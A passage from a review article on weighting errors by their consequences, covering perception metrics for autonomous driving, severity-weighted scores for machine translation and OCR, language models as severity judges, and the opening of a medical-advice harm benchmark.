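The gradient is accurate only for very small errors, as Li and Yang show with a cost of 1/distance. If a detector places an object that is 1 metre away at 0.9 metres, the gradient predicts a change in cost of 0.1, and the real change is 0.11. If it places an object that is 2 metres away at 2.5 metres, the gradient predicts 0.125, and the real change is 0.1. The gradient therefore ranks the two errors in the wrong order. The method also depends on a cost function instead of a planner, and somebody still has to choose and fit that function.

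*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) calculates average precision without running a planner. It counts only objects that are in view and significantly affect motion planning, and it rejects a detection that places the object's nearest surface too far beyond its real position. Leaving out the planner makes the score easier to reproduce, but the evaluator again needs a fixed rule for which objects affect planning.

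Li and Yang accept that planner-based scores depend on the planner, so they recommend testing it thoroughly first and comparing only scores from the same planner. By their account, PKL's planner was validated on less than 200 miles of driving, while QCraft tested its own on 100,000 miles of city roads. Even QCraft's planner needed a human to intervene about once every 111 miles, so its utilities are a weak standard for judging which errors are dangerous.

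A bad planner can also hide a detector's errors. If the planner would drive into a car even when given the real objects, failing to detect that car may barely change the plan. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports 182 simulated runs in which the planner of UniAD, a learned driving system, hit a car. A textbook planner using the same perception completed the route in 31 of those runs, so UniAD's planner caused those collisions. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the cause is unclear.

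Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, score the chosen action against the real scene. They ran detectors at low and high resolution, passed the results to several planners and braking controllers, and calculated how much the higher resolution reduced the loss. Depending on the combination, 34% to 62% of the upgrades to high resolution that changed the loss increased it.

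In one example, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the other detector had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the system misjudged its position and braked hard, which was worse than missing the bus. The share is high partly because the system estimated positions from a single camera image. Most upgrades had no effect. With the nuScenes braking controller, the loss differed in only 273 of 3,376 frames.

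Pham Cong and Luong also found that the same change in perception can help one planner and harm another. They prove that if two planners rank the useful upgrades differently, no single ranking is best for both. A benchmark that scores detectors with one public planner may therefore rank them wrongly for a company that uses another. Tests in simulation can check whether such scores predict driving at all.

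### Judging an error while the car is driving

Dependence on the planner is an advantage when the only goal is to tell whether a particular car is in danger. Antonante, Veer and colleagues designed a warning system for this purpose in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Perception errors are too common for a car to make an emergency stop for each one, so the system raises an alarm only if an error makes the planned path unsafe.

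It assumes that another program has already noticed the error, for instance because the radar reports a car that the camera missed. The system then constructs a plausible version of the real scene with that car included. It predicts many ways in which traffic could develop in both scenes, and calculates a risk cost for each prediction from distances and speeds. Let A be the cost in the perceived scene, B the cost in the plausible scene and θ a limit:

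Relative scenario risk = probability that B > θ, given that A ≤ θ

A high value means the plan looks safe in the scene the car perceives but dangerous in the scene that probably exists. The limit varies with the situation. In the best-performing version, it is the cost that 99% of predictions for the perceived scene stay below, so a manoeuvre that is already risky sets off the alarm only if the error makes it riskier.

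Antonante and colleagues tested the system on 100 simulated scenarios with missed objects, phantom objects and other errors. Of these scenarios, 24 ended in a collision. The system raised an alarm in 22 of the 24 and in 5 of the other 76, for an F1 score of 0.86. On average, the alarm came 4.7 seconds before the collision.

A method based on Topan and colleagues' zones, which are drawn on the assumption that both vehicles may steer into each other, caught 23 of the 24. But its precision was 0.24, so it must have raised an alarm in about 96 of the 100 scenarios. Its F1 score was 0.39. A third method, which compared the probability of a collision with a fixed threshold, scored 0.43.

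The result supports judging errors by their effect on the plan, but the task was easier in the test than it would be on the road. The researchers designed the scenarios by hand and built each plausible scene by adding a little random noise to the true one, so the system always had approximate information about what the car had got wrong. They also used the same 100 scenarios to choose the best of three settings for the limit and to test the system.

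Their mathematical guarantee also doesn't cover the best setting. Their formula requires about 15,000 predictions per scene to locate the 99% limit with the required confidence, but they used 1,000. Even with 1,000, the system needed 0.29 seconds for each assessment, and a car at 14 metres per second travels 4 metres in that time.

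## Do weighted scores predict driving better than plain counts?

The studies so far mostly judged weighted scores by human opinion or by a planner's output on recorded data. A more direct test is to use each detector to drive a car, record what goes wrong and check which score predicted it. Schreier, Renz and colleagues ran this test in CARLA, a driving simulator, for *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023). Their results are the best evidence so far for counting errors equally.

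### Sixteen detectors in the same car

Schreier and colleagues trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, giving 16 detectors. Each detector drove the same 36 routes, each about 1.5 kilometres long, in dense traffic across six towns. The rest of the system stayed the same, including the confidence threshold of 0.3 and the planner, a neural network called PlanT. The car got its lane and the state of the traffic lights, red or not, from the simulator.

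They recorded the total number of collisions and CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route that the car completes with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. They then calculated the correlation between each detection score and each of these outcomes across the 16 detectors.

Two of the scores depend on the planner. Like PKL, they compare the plan based on the real objects with the plan based on the detected ones, but they measure only the distance between the two paths. Average displacement is the mean distance between the paths, and final displacement is the distance between their endpoints. The table gives absolute correlations.

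| Score | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| AP | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| AP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.894 | 0.742 |
| Average displacement | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Final displacement | 0.653 | 0.703 |

AP and NDS don't account for how dangerous a missed object is, yet both predicted collisions better than the two scores that measure an error by its effect on the path. NDS predicted the driving score slightly better than AP did, partly because of its matching rule. AP required a detected box to overlap the real one by 70%, while NDS only required their centres to be within 1 metre of each other. When the researchers removed the error terms from NDS, its correlation with the driving score was still 0.82.

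The detection scores came from the same drives as the collisions, so the scores covered the situations in which the car crashed. A benchmark such as nuScenes scores every detector on recordings of someone else's driving, so its scores may predict collisions less well.

### Weighting by distance

Schreier and colleagues also tested inverse-distance weighting, which weights each object by 1 divided by its distance from the ego vehicle, so a car 5 metres away counts ten times as much as one 50 metres away. The weighting raised AP's correlation with collisions from 0.903 to 0.955 and improved NDS's correlation too. The researchers expected this, since many collisions probably happen when the detector misses something directly ahead.

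However, the correlation with the driving score fell for both. Schreier and colleagues explain that distance weighting rewards cautious cars, which complete less of their routes. Suppose a collision multiplies the driving score by 0.6. A car that finishes its route with one collision scores 60, and a car that stops halfway without a collision scores 50. The car that crashed therefore ranks higher by driving score but lower by collision count.

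The collision count is also flawed, because it is a total rather than a rate. A car that stops halfway has fewer chances to hit anything, so part of the 0.955 could reflect how far the cars drove rather than how safely. Collisions per kilometre would be a better test of the weights.

### How much 16 detectors can show

A correlation from 16 data points is imprecise. A standard way to calculate its margin of error is to convert the correlation r into

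z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.28 for 16 points. For AP, z is 1.49. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.94 and 2.03, which convert back to correlations of 0.74 and 0.97.

| Score | Correlation with collisions | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.903 | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| AP weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
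| Average displacement | 0.770 | 0.44 to 0.92 |

AP clearly predicts collisions in this system, but the intervals overlap too much to show that distance weighting predicts them better or that displacement predicts them worse.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference either, because all three scores describe the same detectors. A paired test would be more sensitive, but it requires the correlation between AP and its weighted version, which Schreier and colleagues don't report. The improvement from 0.903 to 0.955 would be statistically significant if that correlation were 0.97, but not if it were 0.90.

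Both calculations also assume that the 16 detectors are independent. Two versions of the same detector probably make similar mistakes, so the effective sample size is between 8 and 16. With 8, the interval for AP would be 0.55 to 0.98.

### The case for equal counting

A plain count might predict driving well for two reasons. The first is that a detector that finds more objects overall usually finds more of the dangerous ones too, as Bansal and colleagues saw on the Waymo recordings. If recall for dangerous objects always rises and falls with overall recall, weighting the errors doesn't change how detectors rank.

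The other reason is statistical, since a plain count uses every error and a weighted score relies mostly on a few. Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information with an effective sample size:

Effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The break-even example had 94 ordinary misses and 6 critical ones. If a critical miss has 50 times the weight of an ordinary one, the effective sample size is 394²/15,094, or about 10. The weighted comparison is then about as noisy as one based on 10 equally weighted misses. Even if the weights are exactly right, a plain count can rank detectors more reliably on a small test set, as long as detectors with more ordinary misses also tend to have more critical ones.

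A team narrowing down a long list of detectors should therefore start with AP or NDS. Scoring a detector took Schreier and colleagues about four minutes, while driving all the routes took three days.

### Why the result may not generalise

The argument for equal counting is weakest when the detectors are close in quality. Schreier and colleagues recommend offline scores for "rougher comparisons", and they trained half of their detectors for only half as long as the others. When detectors vary widely in quality, any sensible score will seem to predict driving well. If AP's correlation with collisions is 0.90 across a wide range of detectors, and the other causes of collisions stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.72 among detectors with half the spread in AP and to about 0.46 among those with a quarter of the spread. Guo, Caesar and colleagues saw a similar drop when they compared PKL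 with mAP on the nuScenes entries. Counts of critical and ordinary misses are also most likely to diverge among detectors of similar quality, which are the ones a team most needs help choosing between.

The planner-based scores did not get a fair test either. Displacement is a crude substitute for PKL and TIP, and averaging it over every frame can hide rare but serious errors. If one detector shifts the path by 0.1 metres in each of 1,000 frames, its average displacement is 0.1 metres. If another shifts it by 5 metres in 10 of those frames and not at all in the rest, its average is 0.05 metres, although its errors are much more likely to cause a collision.

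All 16 detectors also used the same planner, and Schreier and colleagues acknowledge that another planner might react to different objects. They did not test weights based on time-to-collision, severity or required braking, so their results provide little evidence about the scores from Ceccarelli and Montecchi, Gamerdinger and colleagues or Kaul and colleagues.

A score that penalises dangerous position errors did better in another closed-loop test. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report these correlations with the collision rate in simulation:

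| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

NDS-USC is the average of NDS and a measure of whether each detected box covers the real object, as seen from the car, without placing it too far away. If the near side of a lorry is 20 metres away, NDS penalises a box that places it at 18 metres as much as one that places it at 22 metres. The added measure penalises only the 22-metre box, because that error could make the car brake too late.

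Liao and colleagues created this score themselves, and even with 16 detectors the intervals for 0.806 and 0.925 would overlap. Their new term applies only to objects the detector found. Missed objects affect the result only through NDS, which counts them all equally, so the test supports weighting position errors but provides no evidence about weighting misses.

### Scores for complete driving systems

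Researchers have tested offline scores more often on driving systems than on detectors. Many of these systems plan a path directly from sensor data, so the offline test scores the path instead of a list of objects. The usual score is the planned path's distance from the path a human driver took. It penalises a one-metre deviation towards an empty lane as much as a one-metre deviation towards a lorry.

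*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that instead checks a four-second path against rules, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. It combines the results in the PDM score:

PDM score = no collision × stays on road × (5 × time-to-collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term ranges from 0 to 1. If the car causes a collision with another road user, the score is 0. If it drives safely and comfortably but makes only half the possible progress, the score is 0.79. The formula therefore weights errors by their consequences, though its designers chose the weights by judgement.

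These rules predict closed-loop results much better than displacement does. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) compared 83 planners in the nuPlan simulator. Displacement had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score, while an extended version of the PDM score had a correlation of 0.83. This rose to 0.89 when they also tested each planner from artificial starting points near the end of its planned path, to check whether it could recover from its own mistakes.

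The scores agree partly because nuPlan's closed-loop score uses similar rules. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found that the PDM score did worse in CARLA, which has more complex physics and traffic that reacts to the car. They tested 82 variants of a driving model on the routes that Schreier and colleagues used. The best existing offline score had a correlation of 0.61 with the driving score.

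Earlier researchers multiplied each error by the car's speed, reasoning that errors at high speed do more harm, but this did not improve the correlation with completed routes. Aich and colleagues instead weighted errors by how uncertain the model was and reached a correlation of 0.69. Their weights reflect where a model is likely to fail, not how much harm the failure would do. They also optimised how much each of several errors contributed to the score, which may account for some of the improvement. On longer outdoor drives with a radio-controlled car, the unweighted error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better than the weighted error did.

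### Collisions, progress and the driving score

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published NAVSIM results with results from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes. They found eight driving systems with results on both. The table gives the rank correlation between each NAVSIM score and the Bench2Drive driving score.

| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with driving score |
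|---|---|
| PDM score (all terms) | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Stays on road | 0.71 |
| Time-to-collision | 0.59 |
| No collision | 0.45 |

The collision term, which covers the worst outcome, predicts the driving score least well. One reason is that the systems hardly differ on it. Seven of the eight avoid causing a collision in 97.8% to 98.6% of scenes. With about 12,000 scenes, the sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points. The eighth system, SafeDrive, has the best collision score (99.5%) but the fifth-best driving score. Without SafeDrive, the correlation between the collision and driving scores rises from 0.45 to 0.67.

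Wang and colleagues' own data cast doubt on their claim that SafeDrive got a low driving score because it drove too cautiously and was penalized for slowness. The driving scores come from a version of the test that reports slow driving separately and allows more time. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it in Bench2Drive.

With only eight systems, the approximate 95% interval for the correlation with driving runs from 0.53 to 0.98 for the composite PDM score and from −0.37 to 0.88 for its collision term. The systems also differ in sensors and training data, and a single system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs. The study supports the PDM score over displacement, which had no significant correlation with driving in a related set of seven systems, but it can't show that collisions matter less than progress.

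A simpler explanation for the low correlation for collisions is also that the driving score measures more than safety. In Bench2Drive, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.5. In the stricter version of the test, each penalty for slow driving multiplies it by 0.7, so two of them multiply it by 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. A metric that predicts collisions perfectly could therefore still predict the driving score poorly. To validate consequence weights, researchers need to test them against an outcome measure whose own weights they are willing to defend.

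Traffic that doesn't react can also distort the collision term. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, compared 20 checkpoints of their driving system and found that those with better offline scores for collisions and time-to-collision tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests, while those with better progress scores tended to drive better. They suggest the cause is the recorded traffic, which never makes room for the car. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends confirming results from recorded data with at least one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

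### Errors that change the braking decision

In more recent work, Pham Cong and Luong examined why higher-resolution detection often made the car's decisions worse. They gave the braking controller the true positions of all correctly detected objects, so that errors in estimating distance could not explain the result. In 76% of the frames where higher resolution made braking worse, it had added a nonexistent object that the controller reacted to. In 62% of the frames where it helped, it had detected an object that the car needed to brake for and that lower resolution had missed.

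Across all 850 nuScenes scenes, using the higher resolution in every frame reduced the braking loss by only 1.1%, with an interval from an 18% increase to a 17% reduction. Using it only in the frames where it helped most, at most a fifth of the total, would have reduced the loss by 31%, but a plain count of recovered objects can't be used to identify those frames.

Pham Cong and Luong then trained programs to choose the frames in advance. The program trained on the braking loss reduced that loss by at least 11.9 percentage points more than programs trained on the number of recovered objects or on a risk-weighted count. At least for this controller, the risk weights therefore could not replace the braking decision as a training signal.

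A better decision in one frame doesn't guarantee a better drive. Pham Cong and Luong found 70 nuPlan simulations in which a change in detection affected safety over the next eight seconds. The change's effect on the decision in one frame correctly predicted whether safety would improve or worsen in 57% of them. The 95% interval, 41% to 73%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

Pham Cong and colleagues got a clearer result with their system, which examines only the areas where an object would change the car's action. They tested it in CARLA on 155 routes that require braking, running each route three times.

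| Detection | Share of camera pixels processed | Missed braking episodes per run | Unnecessary hard braking per run | Runs with a preventable collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, low resolution | 4.3% | 0.44 | 4.25 | 1.5% |
| Whole image, medium resolution | 10.2% | 0.35 | 3.90 | 1.7% |
| Whole image, high resolution | 38.4% | 0.33 | 3.97 | 1.1% |
| Selected areas, high resolution | 8.1% | 0.28 | 3.07 | 0.4% |

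Examining only the selected areas led to significantly less unnecessary hard braking than examining the whole image at high resolution, and used about a fifth of the pixels. The difference in preventable collisions was not significant because there were so few, about 2 and 5 in 465 runs (0.4% and 1.1%). The same simple braking controller chose the areas and drove the car, so the benefit might be smaller with a planner that also steers. The test shows that examining areas more closely where errors matter can improve driving, but not that a score with the same priorities would pick the better of two detectors.

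## Translation and transcription: grading each mistake in a text

Evaluators ask people, or more recently language models, how bad each mistake in a text is, because a text has no braking distance or time-to-collision from which to calculate a weight. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, trace the practice in the translation industry to checklists that spread from the late 1990s. Under these checklists, misspelling "receive" carried a smaller penalty than dropping the word "not" from a critical instruction.

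Lommel and colleagues developed MQM as a common framework to replace the checklists. An annotator marks each faulty stretch of text and gives it a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Each severity has a fixed weight, and the score is the sum of the errors' weights, often divided by the number of words. MQM's severity grades describe how much an error damages the translation, rather than how much it would harm someone who relied on the translation.

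### The weights and where they came from

*Preliminary Stage*, part of an online tutorial on MQM, gives default weights of 0 for neutral errors, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for the most severe. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023) uses 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors. Papers also differ on which weights MQM recommends. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) attributes 1, 5 and 10 to MQM, while *LQM* (2026) attributes 1, 5 and 25.

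Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) give the best-documented choice of weights in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights for a major error from 1 up to the MQM standard's 10. For each set of weights, they resampled the test set 10,000 times and counted how often the ranking of translation systems stayed the same. They chose 5 for major errors, 1 for most minor errors and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. With these weights, the full ranking stayed the same in 39% of the samples for English to German and 28% for Chinese to English.

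One alternative, with a major weight of 10, was more stable for German (43%) but less stable for Chinese (19%). It also failed Freitag and colleagues' second criterion, which was to match the ranking from professional translators' overall ratings. Neither criterion involves harm to a reader. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* also chose its weights to keep the ranking stable, and notes that they produce a convenient range of scores.

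Freitag and colleagues left out the critical level because its definition often depends on context, so annotators would struggle to separate critical errors from major ones. This makes annotation easier, but a reversed safety instruction receives no larger penalty than any other clear mistranslation.

### Scoring two translations by hand

Suppose a boiler manual says: "Do not open the valve while the boiler is running. Wait ten minutes, then turn the handle to the left." Two systems translate it into English from another language:

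- **Translation A:** "Do not open the valve while the boiler is runing. Await ten minutes, then turn handle to the left hand."
- **Translation B:** "Open the valve while the boiler is running. Wait ten minutes, then turn the handle to the left."

Translation A has four minor errors: a misspelling, an odd verb, a missing article and an awkward phrase. Translation B has only one error, but a reader who followed its instructions would do something dangerous.

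| Weight of the reversed instruction | Translation A | Translation B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal counting) | 4 | 1 | B |
| 5 (major) | 4 | 5 | A |
| 10 (critical, lower version) | 4 | 10 | A |
| 25 (critical, higher version) | 4 | 25 | A |

The break-even weight is 4, so A scores one point better under Freitag and colleagues' weights. Their annotators mark at most five errors per segment, which is usually a sentence or two. The total penalty for minor slips in one segment is therefore at most 5 points, the same as for one major error. Across a longer text, though, enough misspellings will outweigh a reversed instruction.

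Dividing by length can hide a serious error completely. *LQM* uses this formula:

Score = max(0, 100 × (1 − sum of weights / number of words))

Translation B has 18 words and a critical error worth 25, so its score is 0. If the same error is the only one in a 2,500-word manual, the score is 99. In 2014, Lommel and colleagues gave 99% as an example of a passing score, so a manual that tells people to open the valve could pass. A team that wants to prevent this needs a separate rule, such as rejecting any translation with a critical error.

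### Professional translators re-rate the leading systems

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. In 2020, crowd workers scored its Chinese-to-English segments from 0 to 100, and a mix of researchers and translators scored the English-to-German segments on the same scale. Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators annotate the same test sets with MQM. The sets contained 1,418 English-to-German and 2,000 Chinese-to-English segments.

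For each language pair, they compared ten versions of every text, including three human translations into German and two into English. Six professionals worked on each pair, and three of them annotated each segment, with the whole document in view. Another six professionals gave each segment an overall rating from 0 to 6 without marking errors, and crowd workers used the same scale. The table shows how some versions ranked under each method.

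| Version | WMT raters, 0–100 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| German: OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| German: eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| German: Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| English: second human translation | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| English: VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English: THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| English: DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

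The professionals' rankings differed greatly from WMT's. WMT's raters had placed one human translation into English last of the nine versions they scored, but the professionals placed both human translations ahead of every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the WMT and MQM rankings were negatively correlated.

Most of the change in ranking came from the change of annotators. When the second group of professionals rated the translations on the same scale as the crowd workers, THUNLP dropped from first to seventh and the human translation rose from seventh to second. Switching the professionals from overall ratings to MQM hardly changed the order. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which would explain why they underrated the human paraphrase. The task also differed, because WMT's crowd workers compared the Chinese–English translations with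 a human translation instead of the Chinese text.

The two groups of professionals agree partly because the researchers chose weights that reproduced the overall ratings. However, they published the points from major and minor errors separately, so a reader can estimate the ranking with a major error worth 1 instead of 5. The human translations still come first for both language pairs, and only machine systems within about 0.1 errors per segment of one another change places. For Chinese to English, minor errors account for between 0.74 and 0.82 points per segment in every version, so major errors largely determine the order whatever their weight.

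In this study, the low weight for punctuation did more to determine which machine system ranked best than the high weight for serious errors. Punctuation accounted for 20% of all errors in German, where some systems consistently used the wrong quotation marks. Tohoku-AIP-NTT, the best machine system by MQM, made roughly 0.6 punctuation errors per segment. If every error counted as 1, it would score about 1.8 per segment, against about 1.5 for OPPO and eTranslation.

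Annotators also agreed more when they marked errors with MQM than when they gave overall ratings. Agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.58 with MQM and 0.30 with overall ratings for German, and 0.41 and 0.17 for Chinese to English. Part of the difference may come from sorting MQM scores into seven bins for the comparison. Average German scores were between 0.75 and 2.99 on a scale up to 25, so most segments probably fell into the lowest two bins. In a later comparison reproduced in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), MQM also separated systems into more distinct groups than overall ratings did.

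Average scores still differed more between annotators than between machine systems. For Chinese to English, the most lenient annotator gave 3.50 points per segment on average and the strictest 6.27, while the systems ranged only from 5.03 to 5.85. For a fair comparison, the same people therefore need to rate every system, as they did here. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking takes 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. MQM cost three times as much as overall ratings.

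### MQM in 2025 and 2026

In *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) report that WMT adopted MQM for its human evaluations in 2021. They argue that scores for single sentences are too unreliable to use, since even trained linguists disagree about where an error begins and how severe it is. They recommend samples of more than 200 sentences for a stable score.

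Recent studies keep the basic method but change the error types, the weights or the annotators. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) reuses Freitag and colleagues' guidelines and severity levels. *LQM* sorts errors into six linguistic levels and restores the critical grade with a weight of 25.

Qualified annotators are hard to find. For *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), only two of 24 recruits finished marking the errors in five sets of translations for 33 companies. The companies' official translations ranked last, behind those by language models, and had an especially large number of style errors. Giving style errors a low weight might have changed the ranking.

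Language models can mark the errors instead. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) applied Freitag and colleagues' weights to errors that a language model identified. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) gives weights of 0, 1 and 5 to errors that models flag in translated comics. All three models it tested assigned fewer penalty points per 100 words when they were given the page image than when they had only the text. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from which errors the models flagged and how they graded them.

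### Grading every wrong character

Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, apply severity grades to optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text into digital text. The standard score is the character error rate (CER):

CER = number of edits / number of characters in the correct text

An edit is a wrong, missing or extra character. If a system writes "strategicallv" for "strategically" or turns the agency acronym AGFD into ACFD, the mistake counts as one edit. A reader can easily correct the first mistake but has no way of knowing about the second.

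Nguyen and Zang keep the formula but give each edit a weight from 0 to 1 instead of counting it as 1. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash Preview, compares the correct text with the system's output and grades each edit on a five-level scale.

| Level | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cosmetic |
| 1 | 0.25 | Obvious error that the context corrects |
| 2 | 0.5 | Real word that looks slightly odd, so a reader may notice |
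| 3 | 0.75 | Visible error, but the original is lost |
| 4 | 1 | "Reads perfectly, is false" |

The weight is the average of the levels' values, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each level. If the model gives level 1 (value 0.25) a probability of 60% and level 2 (value 0.5) a probability of 40%, the weight is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35.

In one example, a system's output differed from the correct text by six edits in a line of 35 characters, for a character error rate (CER) of 6/35, or 0.171. The weights of the six edits added up to 1.90, so the weighted rate was 0.054. A change from a capital to a small letter and an extra space each had a weight of zero. Most of the total came from one wrong word, which counted as three edits. This is a weakness of the method, because a wrong word with three moderately weighted edits can raise the weighted rate more than a single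 wrong letter that turns one name into another.

The levels measure whether a reader could notice and repair the error, which is closer to controllability in ISO 26262 (the chance that people can still prevent harm) than to severity. The model's instructions give level 4 to a meeting time changed from 3pm to 8pm and a birth year changed from 1999 to 1989, and an undetectable error in a safety limit could not score higher.

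### Agreement with readers

Nguyen and Zang asked readers of English, Vietnamese and Chinese to grade about 85 single edits per language on the same five levels. The model's weights correlated with the readers' average grades at 0.81, 0.66 and 0.82. But a rule that only checks whether an edit affects letters or digits, rather than spaces, punctuation or symbols, reached 0.79, 0.69 and 0.79. Much of the agreement therefore comes from separating cosmetic edits from the rest.

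The readers also graded about 180 whole transcriptions per language. Normalized CER, a common variant, ignores spaces, punctuation, symbols and capitalization, and counts all remaining edits equally. The table shows each score's rank correlation with the readers' grades.

| Score | English | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CER | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Normalized CER | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
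| Severity-weighted CER | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Most of the improvement in English and Vietnamese came from discounting trivial errors, as with punctuation in the translation study. Nguyen and Zang recommend normalized CER for scoring whole transcriptions, and the weights for finding the worst errors and for choosing between two transcriptions when CER is tied or the two scores disagree.

To test that second use, they collected about 175 pairs of transcriptions per language that ordinary CER and the weighted score had ranked in opposite order. Readers agreed with the weighted score on 71% of the English pairs, 79% of the Vietnamese and 78% of the Chinese, and with normalized CER on 58%, 80% and 60%. The weights therefore helped in two of the three languages, but the researchers selected the pairs for disagreement, so we can't tell from them how often such reversals happen.

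The result also depends on how edits that the model failed to grade are weighted. Nguyen and Zang had set a success criterion in advance for pairs in which the output with the higher CER was mostly right. The weighted score missed this criterion when they gave the ungraded edits the maximum weight of 1, but met it after they asked the model about those edits again.

The study compares four general vision-language models with EasyOCR, a conventional system, on lines where both systems' output needed the same number of edits to correct. The general models' errors were typically worse in Chinese and Vietnamese and milder in English, French and Spanish, but only 8 of the 24 differences were statistically significant. This is the closest the study comes to ranking complete OCR systems by the weighted score.

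The types of error differed more clearly. In printed German, 30% of the general models' letter errors produced another real word, compared with 4% for conventional systems. A spell-checker would miss these errors, so a team that relies on spell-checking might prefer a conventional system even if it makes slightly more mistakes.

### Do language models judge severity as people do?

Nguyen and Zang's readers learned the same five levels that the model used, so their study mainly tests whether the model applies the rubric as people do. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, gave neither people nor models a rubric. They wrote Chinese descriptions of photographs, then changed one character in each so that it misstated a person's age, gender, clothing colour or clothing type.

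In the main experiment, 25 university students rated 32 wrong descriptions of eight photographs on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated each description twice, once next to the photograph and once next to a correct description. Four language models did the same task three times, although two could process only text. For the text-only condition, the table shows how many points lower each error scored than a wrong age. A negative number means people or models considered the error milder than a wrong age.

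| Judge | Wrong gender | Wrong colour | Wrong type of clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 12 | −8 |
| Doubao | 22 | 4 | −3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | −1 | −8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | −4 | −11 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | −1 | −9 |

All four models treated a wrong gender as the worst error, as people did. People also treated a wrong colour as clearly worse than a wrong age, but for three of the models the difference was not significant. Doubao ranked the errors in the same order as people, though its gap between colour and age was not significant either.

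If one captioning system often got colours wrong and another got ages wrong equally often, people would prefer the second, but three of the four models would rate them about the same. The overall correlations between the models' judgements and people's don't show this difference. In the text-only condition, they ranged from 0.72 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for DeepSeek-V3, which would look acceptable in many evaluations. When judging from the photographs, GPT-4o and Doubao had correlations of only 0.60 and 0.68.

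People's judgements also vary. In the 2020 experiment that Sun and colleagues adapted, participants rated a wrong colour as the worst error and a wrong age as the mildest, whereas the students rated a wrong gender as the worst and a wrong type of clothing as the mildest. Sun and colleagues suggest the ratings differ because the earlier participants worked online and saw the correct description along with the photograph.

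The experiment was small, and its models are old by the standards of late 2026. The judgments of Nguyen and Zang's newer model correlated with people's about as well or slightly better, but the task was different and the instructions were detailed, so we can't tell from the two studies whether models have become better at judging severity. Evaluators who use language models to grade translations, medical advice or factual answers should therefore compare the grades with people's separately for each type of error.

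## Medical advice: weighting errors by possible harm to the patient

The severity grades for translations describe damage to a text. Doctors who grade medical advice can get closer to harm itself, because they can judge what might happen to a patient who received the advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses such judgements in a benchmark called NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine). It scores the plan that a language model proposes for a patient and weights each mistake by the harm it could do. The researchers revised the benchmark in July 2026, with newer models and different weights.

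### Rating 4,249 possible actions

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient. Wu and colleagues chose 100 of them, ten from each of ten specialties. Physicians then wrote 1,000 variants that change details of a case without changing what the doctor should do, which makes 1,100 tasks for each model.

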